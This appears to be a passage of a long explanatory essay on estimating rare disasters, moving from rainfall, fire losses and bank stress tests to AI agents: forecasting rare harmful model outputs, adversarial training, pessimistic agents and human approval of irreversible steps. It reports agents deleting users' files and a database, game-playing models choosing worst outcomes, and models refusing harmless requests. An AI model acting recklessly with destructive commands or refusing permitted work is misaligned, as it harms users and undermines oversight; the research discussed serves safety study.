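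Only GPT-5.2's two accidents could have come from underestimating a tail risk in the usual sense, because Gemini chose the worst outcome directly and so cannot have thought it unlikely. GPT-5.2 may have underestimated the chance of an accident, or it may have judged the chance correctly and accepted it because time was running out. The deadline's effect on its play suggests that pressure mattered, as does the finding that no model ever chose even a symbolic concession when it was losing. However, nobody dies in a game, so a player that tries only to win may be following the instructions sensibly.

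### Too much caution

Agents are trained on plenty of text about AI disasters, both factual and fictional, which is a reason to doubt that they underrate the harm they can do. The language models that Kauk questioned did not treat the risk of an AI catastrophe as negligible. But an agent cannot work out from a high estimate of AI risk in general whether its next command will delete the wrong folder.

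Agents also refuse harmless requests, which suggests that they sometimes overestimate harm. In tests of cybersecurity coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In *AURA-Eval*, open-weight models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models, even when they could have done the task safely.

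Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acted recklessly and refused needlessly substantially less often than Opus 4.7. A change in general caution would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other, so the model must have become better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. The results for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, look more like lower general caution. In security tests without the usual added safeguards, it had the highest rate of helping with legitimate tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

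Refusals are only an indirect measure of how much a model overestimates harm. A model may refuse because it was trained to avoid a topic, without estimating any harm, and separate filters also block many requests. Pogorelec reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, while Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong. A fall in blocked requests can therefore come from better filters, even if the model's estimates of harm haven't changed.

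### Asking before the act

An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking an agent for the probability of harm just before it acts, then comparing the answer with how often the action does harm. For example, the evaluator could set up 1,000 simulated computers that the agent can't tell apart, and have it run a cleanup command on each. On 50 of them, the command destroys data that nobody can restore, so the chance of harm is 5%. Before each run, the evaluator asks the agent how likely the command is to destroy such data and how much would be lost. In a second set of runs, the evaluator asks nothing, because the question might make the agent more careful.

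The evaluator then changes one condition at a time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Why the agent runs the command | Its stated probability | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of harm | Far below 5%, even with the relevant facts | Learning that the true figure is 5% |
| Ignorance of the situation | Far below 5%, but about right once it has the facts | Facts such as which programs use the folder |
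| Pressure to finish | About 5% | Removing the deadline or the reward for finishing |
| Harm not weighed at all | About 5% when asked | Perhaps the question itself |

*AURA-Eval* and Anthropic's replayed sessions both pause an agent just before a dangerous decision, so it would be easy to add a question about how likely the action is to cause harm. The evaluator would also need many different situations, some of them harmless, to check calibration across the whole range of stated probabilities and catch overestimates as well as underestimates.

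The probability an agent states may not be the estimate that guides its behaviour, if any estimate does. Changes in its behaviour after it learns the true risk are therefore better evidence than the stated number alone. If an agent puts the risk of harm from a command at 0.1%, learns that the true figure is 5% and still runs the command, its low estimate was not the main cause of its decision. Agents that suspect they are being tested may also act more carefully than they would in real use.

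In a simulation, the evaluator sets the rate of harm and could make it 1 in 10,000. Someone has to measure the rate in real work, where a harm that rare may not appear even once in thousands of tries.

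## Can the missing crises be supplied in training?

Developers whose data contain no crisis can try to supply one, but every method replaces the missing data with an assumption. They can extrapolate from smaller losses, use data on disasters from other times and places, simulate disasters, or change the training objective. Bank regulators go further and order banks to assume a crisis.

### Extending the curve of smaller losses

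Extreme value theory rests on a theorem from the 1970s. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If a loss has passed the threshold u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than x is

(1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the fatness of the tail. A positive ξ gives a fat tail (the Pareto losses with an exponent of 1.5 have a ξ of 0.67), while a negative one puts a ceiling on losses. A statistician chooses the threshold, fits β and ξ to the observations above it, and extends the curve. If k observations a year exceed the threshold on average, the level they should exceed once in N years is

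u + (β/ξ) × ((kN)^ξ − 1).

OpenTURNS's *Estimate a GPD on the daily rainfall data*, a guide to a statistics program, applies the method to 48 years of rainfall in south-west England. With a threshold of 30 mm, exceeded on about 3.16 days a year, β is 7.45 mm and ξ is 0.184. The 100-year level is then 30 + 40.4 × (316^0.184 − 1), or about 106 mm in a day.

The usual approximation forces the 95% interval around that figure to be symmetrical, giving 65 to 147 mm. A second method, which keeps every level that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, gives 81 to 185 mm. This lopsided interval is more credible because 48 years of rainfall data can rule out a low level more easily than a high one. Since the level could plausibly be as high as 185 mm, a drain built for 106 mm might be far too small.

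The result also depends heavily on the threshold and on the largest observations. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, fitted the distribution to 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner each. The largest was 263 million. These are some of the estimates, in millions of kroner:

| Threshold and data | Level that one loss in 1,000 exceeds | Level that one loss in 10,000 exceeds |
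|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 147 | 770 |
| 10 million | 95 | 306 |
| 10 million, without the largest loss | 77 | 201 |
| 10 million, with an extra loss of 350 million | 118 | 469 |

Leaving out a single fire lowers the one-in-10,000 level by a third, so the method only partly corrects for a missing disaster. The theory doesn't determine the threshold. If it is too low, the theorem may not apply, and if it is too high, few losses remain to fit. Bad incentives can also affect the estimate, even when the method is sound. McNeil notes that insurers competing for customers may favour a high threshold because, on these data, it gives a lower price.

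The average size of the worst losses is harder to estimate than the level they exceed. *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005), a set of lecture slides on the same fires, estimates that 1% of losses exceed 27.3 million kroner, with an interval of 23.3 to 33.1 million. It estimates the average of those losses at 58.2 million, with a much wider interval of 41.6 to 154.7 million.

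A second set of slides, Embrechts, Frey and McNeil's *Maxima and Worst Cases* (2005), estimates the risk of a record fall in share prices as of the evening of Friday 16 October 1987. The slides fit a related distribution to the worst daily fall in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, in each year since 1960. The largest of these falls was 6.7%. Under the fitted distribution, a fall of 6.83% is expected once in 40 years, and the chance of a new record in the next year is 2.7%. On the following Monday, a portfolio lost 22.9% of its value, according to VoxEU's *Here be dragons*.

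A fall that large has a chance of less than one in 1,000 a year under the fitted distribution, which was still far better than a normal distribution. Its once-in-1,000-years fall is about 20%, while VoxEU gets 4.5% from a normal distribution fitted to 88 years of data that include the crash. But the 20% is very imprecise, since lowering or raising ξ by one standard error, with the other parameters fixed, changes it to 9% or 53%.

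This kind of extrapolation works only if the causes of the largest losses also produced the smaller ones. A lender's data in 2005 contained no national falls in house prices, and the many small losses in it came mostly from individual misfortunes such as illness and unemployment.

### Crises from other times and places

A lender can instead borrow a crisis from another country or century. Suppose x describes the conditions that matter, such as the fall in house prices and the amount that borrowers owe. The borrowed record helps if

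P(loss | x, there) = P(loss | x, here).

Training data can come from a place or period where crises were more common, but the same conditions must lead to the same losses in both. Tropical cyclones roughly meet this requirement, which is why data on strong storms in one ocean helped an AI model forecast those in another. Massachusetts mortgages met it less well, because the borrowers in the state's earlier crash were mostly not subprime.

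A 1992 American law required the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to test whether the two companies could survive a repeat of a past regional crisis. These government-sponsored companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages by mid-2008. The regulator had to find the worst losses on loans made over at least two years in neighbouring states that had at least 5% of the US population between them. It chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and checked every quarter whether the companies had enough capital to survive ten years of similar losses.

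Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. Actual defaults in the crisis were four to five times as high as the regulator's model predicted. The borrowed crisis was too mild. House prices in the test fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in reality. Prices in the test also rose for the first ten quarters, while new loans were becoming more likely to default.

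The model was also out of date, because the regulator had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it, although lending standards changed. When Frame and colleagues refitted it every quarter on recent loans, its forecasts of defaults rose substantially from 2005. Adding credit scores and loan documentation improved them further. Including a regional crisis in the data therefore did not make up for leaving out the change in lending.

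Flood engineers sometimes take storms observed nearby and treat them as if they had occurred over the place they want to protect. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* tested this method in southeast Texas. Of the most severe 2% of storms, only 3% had a close match in a catalogue of these transferred storms, compared with 33% in an equally large catalogue of local storms.

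### Simulating the crisis

A physics model can produce heatwaves that nobody has recorded, but an ordinary simulation must run for at least ten times as long as the average gap between such events to estimate their frequency well. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by concentrating it on the runs most likely to produce a heatwave. The method starts with 400 simulations of a summer in PlaSim, a simplified climate model. At set times, an AI weather model forecasts how hot each run will be in the target week. The algorithm copies the runs heading for a heatwave, ends some of the others, and continues in PlaSim. To keep the estimated probabilities correct, it also adjusts the weight of each run, so if it splits one into ten copies, each counts a tenth as much.

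They compared several methods with 50,000 ordinary PlaSim summers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 guided runs | Accurate for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years |
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate only up to about one in 50 years |
| Extreme value theory, fitted to 400 ordinary runs | Range includes the right answer but is up to four times as wide as for guided runs |
| AI weather model alone, 50,000 runs | Wrong even for heatwaves that come once in a decade |

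The AI model had trained on only 100 simulated years. It could not estimate how often extreme heat occurs, but it could identify which simulation runs were heading towards it. Using the model to guide the simulations produced examples of a heatwave expected once in 10,000 years with less than a hundredth of the usual computation, although over France it reduced the computation needed for a given precision only about tenfold.

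These probabilities are correct for PlaSim with an unchanging climate. Lancelin and colleagues say they did not examine how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones.

Other researchers construct a disaster directly. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, altered Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022, until it resembled Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American East Coast in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physics with learned corrections. A computer can work out how each starting value affects its forecast, so gradient descent can adjust those values step by step. Over 1,000 steps, they reduced the sum

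(forecast − target)² + a × (change to the starting weather)² + b × (change in the first hour)²,

where the target was a deep storm near the place where Sandy came ashore, and a and b set the penalties on large or abrupt changes.

The altered storm turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane. With a penalty five times as large, the pressure was about 940 hPa, so the severity depended partly on the researchers' choice of penalty. The method doesn't estimate the storm's probability, and none of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a similar storm. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

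StormGen, the rainfall generator from *Generated storm lifecycles*, learns from past storms instead of searching for a chosen outcome. Its catalogue contained close matches for 45% of the most severe 2% of storms, compared with 33% for observed storms, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also trained StormGen without Hurricane Harvey, then gave it one hour of Harvey's rain, from which it generated 64 continuations lasting 32 to 96 hours. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm of rain in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data.

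StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* recommends treating them as scenarios, not as extra years of data. Its evidence that the generated storms improve flood planning is weak. It reports that adding them to a catalogue of 12 past storms raises the share of later floods the catalogue matches, but it gives the increase as from 60% to 76% in one place and from 72% to 97% in another. The second pair of figures comes from using altered historical rainfall in place of StormGen's output.

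A simulator contains only the causes its builders or its training data put into it. Suppose a lender simulates a million years of house prices with a model in which a national crash has a 0.2% chance each year. The simulation will produce about 2,000 crashes and reproduce the assumed 0.2% rate, even if the true chance is 2%. If the simulated lenders always check borrowers' incomes, none of those crashes will show what happens when lenders stop checking. Simulation works better for heatwaves because the same laws of physics apply to mild and extreme weather.

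### Changing what training rewards

If a record contains a few crises, developers can give them more weight in training. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) suggests that such weighting, or training on a more balanced sample, may help AI models predict extreme rainfall.

Simple weighting distorts probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is p, and training counts each crisis w times under the logarithmic score. The best forecast q then satisfies

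q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

If crises make up 1% of the record (p) and each counts 20 times as much as a calm example (w), the model learns to forecast a 17% chance of crisis. Dividing its forecast odds by 20 restores the 1%. If the record contains no crises, there is nothing to reweight, and the forecast that best fits the record is still zero.

Giving more weight to high thresholds in the CRPS avoids this distortion, because it doesn't reward a dishonest forecast. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tried this on forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They weighted errors at thresholds above 12.5 metres per second six times as heavily as errors at lower thresholds. About 2.5% of observations exceeded that speed.

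They also tried adding a penalty for poor tail calibration to the ordinary CRPS. The penalty combines the occurrence and severity checks from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Both checks are necessary, because a penalty based on the severity check alone made the forecasts much worse in other respects.

They compared three kinds of model, each with and without the changes. The linear model and the first neural network both assume that wind follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, while the generative network makes no such assumption. These are the effects on later data:

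| Model and change in training | Average CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weighted score | 0.1% worse | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Linear, tail penalty | 4.8% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Neural network, weighted score | 0.1% worse | 10% better | 49% better |
| Neural network, tail penalty | 0.1% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
| Generative network, weighted score | 0.2% worse | 1% better | 49% better |
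| Generative network, tail penalty | 1.0% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |

The weighted score offered the better trade-off, since it removed almost half of the tail error and barely reduced average accuracy. The 187% worsening in the linear model's overall calibration is large in relative terms because that calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, it was smaller than the improvement in the tail.

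The original error came from randomness in training as well as from missing data. Wessel and colleagues trained each network 100 times on the same data with different random starting values. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS, but some were fairly well calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. If a developer chose among them by average score, the tail calibration of the chosen version would be almost random.

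The training data contained plenty of winds above 12.5 metres per second, but the researchers had too little data to study much higher speeds. The severity check cannot work on a calm record because it requires at least one extreme outcome. The weighted score makes the forecast worse on such a record, because it raises the penalty for giving any probability to levels that the record never reached and so pushes that probability even harder towards zero.

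### A crisis by decree

After 2008, bank regulators stopped relying on recent data to include a crisis. In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed value at risk to its rules. A bank calculates what its current holdings could lose if prices moved as they did during a 12-month period of severe stress. It must hold capital against this figure as well as its ordinary value at risk.

Stressed value at risk doesn't fall when markets are calm. For a $100 million portfolio with daily volatility of 0.5% now and 2% in the stress period, ordinary value at risk is about $1.2 million and the stressed version about $4.7 million. If volatility rises to 2%, the ordinary figure quadruples, but the sum of the two rises by only 60%. The bank therefore can't borrow as much in quiet years and has less need to sell when volatility rises.

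In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses in a crisis scenario that the regulator chooses, so nobody has to estimate how likely the crisis is. In February 2009 the American government announced such a test for the 19 largest banking companies. The test helped restore confidence, partly because the Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any company that fell short and could not raise it privately. The Federal Reserve then made the tests annual.

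Critics point out that the chosen crisis may be the wrong one. For example, the one-day shocks of March 2020 were mostly larger than those of 2008, which banks were using to calculate stressed value at risk. Old data also contain no prices for new kinds of asset, so banks have to substitute prices for similar assets.

The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows that a rule can fail even when it includes a crisis. When the test took effect in 2002, economists including Joseph Stiglitz judged that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met its standard. Both met it comfortably in all 24 quarters to June 2008. The government took control of them that September, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

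Frame and colleagues suggest that one reason the regulator never updated its model was that the law required it to publish the whole model, which made changes cumbersome. The test also covered only mortgages already on the companies' books, while loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. With an updated model that included more facts about borrowers, the test would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the scenario had also used the actual fall in prices, the test would have revealed the shortage by the end of 2006, but nobody knew in advance how prices would fall.

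They don't conclude that a scenario milder than the eventual crisis is necessarily a mistake. Holding enough capital to protect a lender against every imaginable crash may cost more than it is worth. Choosing the scenario is therefore partly a judgment about how much safety is worth paying for, which better data alone cannot settle.

### What each method must assume

| Method | What it can supply | What it must assume |
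|---|---|---|
| Extreme value theory | Probability and size | The causes of the largest losses also produced the smaller ones above the threshold |
| Older or foreign records | Probability and size | The same conditions lead to the same losses, and to estimate probability, crises are about as common here as there |
| Guided simulation | Probability and size | The simulator contains the causes of the crisis and gives them the right frequency |
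| Gradient descent and generated storms | Examples of severe events | The examples are realistic, and their probability comes from another source |
| Weighted scores and tail penalties | Better use of recorded extremes | The record contains enough extremes to learn from |
| Stress tests and stressed value at risk | Size of loss in a chosen crisis | The next crisis is no worse than the chosen one and affects the bank in a similar way |

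For the lender in 2005, a stress test was the easiest of these methods to use. The lender could have calculated its losses from a 20% nationwide fall in house prices without first estimating how likely one was. To estimate those losses accurately, it would still have needed to know that other lenders had stopped checking incomes.

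## How can an agent be kept from disasters that no training can show it?

Regulators can order banks to prepare for a crash because they know roughly what a crash looks like. Developers of AI agents often cannot name the disaster in advance, so they run the agent on many tasks and look for failures. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks takes about three million trials without a disaster. If one trial ends in disaster, it takes about 4.7 million trials in total. At ten minutes per task, three million trials take 57 years of running time, although many copies of the agent can work at once.

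The trials must also reflect the conditions in which the agent will be used. Suppose one user in 1,000 has an unusual folder layout, and the agent deletes the files of one in 100 of these users. The overall rate is one in 100,000, but if every test computer has the usual layout, even three billion trials won't reveal the problem.

### Forecasting the worst query

Recording only whether each trial passed or failed leaves out how likely it was to fail. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, measures the probability of a harmful answer for each query in a small test, then forecasts how high that probability will be for the worst query in a much larger set.

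The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory. If p is the failure probability of the worst query among n, then −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.8:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst one | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.001% | 11.5 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.06% | 7.4 |
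| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.28% | 5.9 |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests for dangerous information, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. As with the rainfall forecasts, a curve that fits ordinary cases can give very inaccurate estimates of the extremes.

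Ten values are few to base a forecast on, and Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their method can make up for a test that is too small but not for one that leaves out the unusual folder layout.

### One chance in 10,000 from 500 samples

Forecasts of this kind need each query's failure probability, which takes many samples to measure when it is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, the method developers use to study rare events in simulators. They draw responses from a second model that fails more often, and weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second.

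Suppose the original model fails on a query once in 10,000 times and the second model fails 20% of the time. If every failure has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses from the second model will be failures, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 9%. Five hundred responses from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time, and matching the 9% error would take about 1.25 million responses from that model.

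The gain is smaller for real failures because their weights are unequal. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

The method can also miss failures that the second model rarely produces. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a kind that the second model produces only once in 100,000 responses. In 99.5% of runs, a sample of 500 responses will contain no failures of this kind, and the estimate will be half the true value. In the remaining runs, it will be about 100 times too high. Like the observed frequency of crises, the estimate is right on average but usually too low.

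Angell and colleagues also found that rephrasing a query without changing its meaning could shift the failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to use in general. Estimates for many queries are more informative. If one test query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 1%, the chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. When the researchers split 7,725 rephrased queries into two groups, estimates from the smaller group predicted the worst cases in the larger one well. But the method requires the model's weights and a second language model to judge which responses are failures. The tests covered only single answers, not long series of actions.

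*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. The method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. If a tenth of responses exceed 1,000 words, a tenth of those exceed 2,000, and a fifth of those exceed 4,000, the chance of a response above 4,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. At each stage, the sampler concentrates on prompts whose responses passed the previous threshold. The method took as few as 200 evaluations for behaviours such as extremely long answers. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also needs a measure of how close a response came to disaster, which a sudden failure may not provide.

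### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Researchers comparing these methods need a way to grade them. Squared error, like the Brier score, barely penalises an estimate of zero. Scores based on the ratio of the estimate to the truth avoid that problem but become infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the penalty

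∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, taken from the true probability q to the estimate p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive the same penalty. If α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times as large as for the high one. The penalty is proper for any α.

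The best method depended on α. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often small language models would choose a given word fragment next, where the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true values from earlier runs on 4.3 billion random inputs. Two methods often returned zero for the rarest fragments. When α was set to penalize underestimates and overestimates equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method performed best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. The models had at most four layers, so the result is weak evidence about which method would suit a leading model. But a developer checking for catastrophic failures has good reason to prefer the heavier penalty on underestimates.

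### Training against invented disasters

Even an excellent estimate covers only failures that someone has defined. Other researchers have looked for rules that keep an agent safe without a good estimate of the danger.

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. In his proposal, a judge can recognise a catastrophe in any record of observations and actions, including an invented one. Before each real task, the developer searches through all possible environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If the search finds one, the developer adds the record to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again, so the agent can learn from disasters that have never happened.

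Christiano argues that this process must end if the agent learns competently, because the number of corrections is at most roughly the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free behaviour. But the search is too long to complete, since even ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give 10^20 sequences to check. A practical version replaces the search with an adversary, a second AI system trained to invent situations in which the agent fails. It might invent a computer on which a cleanup command reaches the user's home folder. An accident of this kind deleted nearly all the files of one GPT-5.6 Sol user. Christiano doubted that adversarial training could work alone, and the post reports no experiments.

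The agent also gives up some reward. It aims to match only the best behaviour that never involves a catastrophic decision, so it must abandon a shortcut that is safe on almost every computer if the adversary can find a plausible one where it isn't. A commenter on the post questioned whether fully safe behaviour exists, because an environment that can do anything can produce a disaster whatever the agent does. The developer must therefore limit which environments count or have the judge assess the agent's decisions as well as the outcome. The judge must also understand those decisions, but Christiano expected that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person.

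### Acting on the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a probability that it updates on experience. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their total probability exceeds a level β. It scores each behaviour by its lowest expected reward in any of those worlds, then chooses the behaviour with the highest score. If the highest score is zero, it lets a trusted mentor act instead.

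Suppose an agent is deciding how to free some disk space, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| Possible world | Probability | Reward for deleting a folder | Reward for compressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder is temporary | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Another program uses it occasionally | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| It holds the user's only copy of a project | 4% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Any change to it destroys the project | 1% | 0 | 0 |

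An agent that maximises the average reward deletes the folder, because deleting averages 0.83 against 0.59. A pessimistic agent with β at 90% also deletes it, because it considers only the first two worlds. With β at 97%, it also considers the third world and compresses the folder instead. At 99.5%, it considers all four and asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a wide class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause one. Each such event has a hypothetical twin of the true world, which behaves identently until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. Before the event, both worlds assign the same probability to every observation, so calm experience cannot make the twin less probable relative to the true world. As long as the agent considers the twin, any action that causes the event has a worst case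 of zero reward, so the agent avoids it or asks its mentor. The agent only needs to give the disaster a high enough probability to keep considering the twin, even if that probability is inaccurate.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event through an action the mentor didn't choose is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. An agent that pessimistic has to take very strange worlds seriously. The rule also discourages good events that have never happened, such as a new cure. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

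Over unlimited time, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and their agent needs far too much computation to be built for anything but very simple sets of worlds.

### Penalties for lost options

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise an agent for changing what it could achieve later. They give it a set of other goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still collect if it switched to that goal. The adjusted reward for an action is

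R − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ after the action − Qᵢ after doing nothing|) / (Σ Qᵢ after doing nothing),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent could collect 10, 8 and 6 on three other goals, and deleting a database would reduce the first to zero. The penalty is 10/24, or 0.42, before multiplying by λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the deletion is worth it only if it brings at least 0.28 more reward than doing nothing. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no reason to avoid being switched off.

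In five small grid worlds, a planning agent with this penalty reached the best outcome each time. An ordinary agent bumped into a person and pushed a crate into a corner, where the crate was permanently stuck. In one world, five random goals were enough to prevent the damage. But with λ above 1, agents never finished a task that ended the game, because ending it removed every other option. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a single extra goal to extend the method to SafeLife, a larger game with many possible side effects.

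The agents in the grid worlds explored at random for 4,000 games while learning the values of the other goals, so they had probably pushed many crates into corners. The experiment therefore shows that a designer doesn't have to list the damage to avoid, but not that an agent can avoid damage it has never experienced. An agent will also calculate almost no penalty for deleting a folder it wrongly believes is temporary.

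A simpler method is to penalise agents for harm that the designers have defined. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested this on language-model agents that could do favours for one team at the risk of damaging an absent team's work. The penalty cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strength of a similar penalty automatically. After each action,

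new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With a loss of 1 for a violation, 0 for a safe action, and a target of 1%, one violation raises λ by as much as 99 safe actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below the target, even if an opponent chooses the situations, provided that a high enough λ makes the agent safe. In tests on coding tasks and text games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

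This method controls frequent, small harms well. For a disaster, the correction comes only after the damage is done, and every calm day before then lowers λ further. Banks had the same problem when quiet markets lowered their value at risk and allowed them to borrow more.

### Asking before irreversible steps

The remaining option is for the agent to ask a person for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor and must survive every round, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances in each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe per round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, any agent either keeps asking its mentor indefinitely or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn,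 the agent can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the mentor.

The standard for success is much stricter than in ordinary learning. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million would normally be doing well, because its error rate is falling, but it has failed if each mistake is a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total extra risk, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

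To limit the time people spend on approvals, developers can require them only for steps that the agent cannot undo. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines these as actions that change something outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or a database entry, and that the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse by itself. If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day and 20 meet that definition, a person who spends two minutes on each of the 20 needs 40 minutes a day, compared with about 33 hours to review every step.

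Developers cannot rely on the agent to decide when to ask. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers until models should have declined most questions, but they kept answering. They would have scored much better by acting on the confidence they stated. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions of an agent learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous. A program outside the model avoids this weakness by blocking certain actions until a person approves them.

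Approval has weaknesses too. If one request in 10,000 is disastrous, a reviewer who gets 20 a day will see one about every 500 days, and after a year of harmless requests may approve the next without reading it. The proofs also assume that a mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter point out that it can be harder to recognise the danger in an action the agent has chosen.

Undoing damage is easier when it is possible, because no one has to spot the danger beforehand. For example, Replit recovered the database that its agent had erased. But restoring a backup doesn't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again, and the backup is useless if the agent can delete it too.

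### A disaster on nobody's list

The main objection to the pessimistic agent is that it considers only the worlds on its own list. Without the last two rows of the table, the agent would delete the folder however high β was. Cohen and Hutter's proof assumes that the list contains the true world and, for each event, its twin. They can justify this by including every world that a computer could simulate, but no real agent can work through such a list. A practical agent would get its list from training, and if the training record is calm, the disaster may be missing from the list just as it is missing from an estimate.

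The objection is weaker for language models, because their training text describes many disasters they have not caused themselves. Yet in *AURA-Eval*, agents often failed to connect such knowledge with the action they were considering. A developer could instead add a vague entry to the list, such as "this kind of action has never been tried here and may ruin everything". That entry covers disasters nobody has imagined, but it applies to every new kind of action, so the agent must keep asking for help. Plaut and colleagues' result suggests that these repeated requests are unavoidable unless the agent can learn what its mentor would do.

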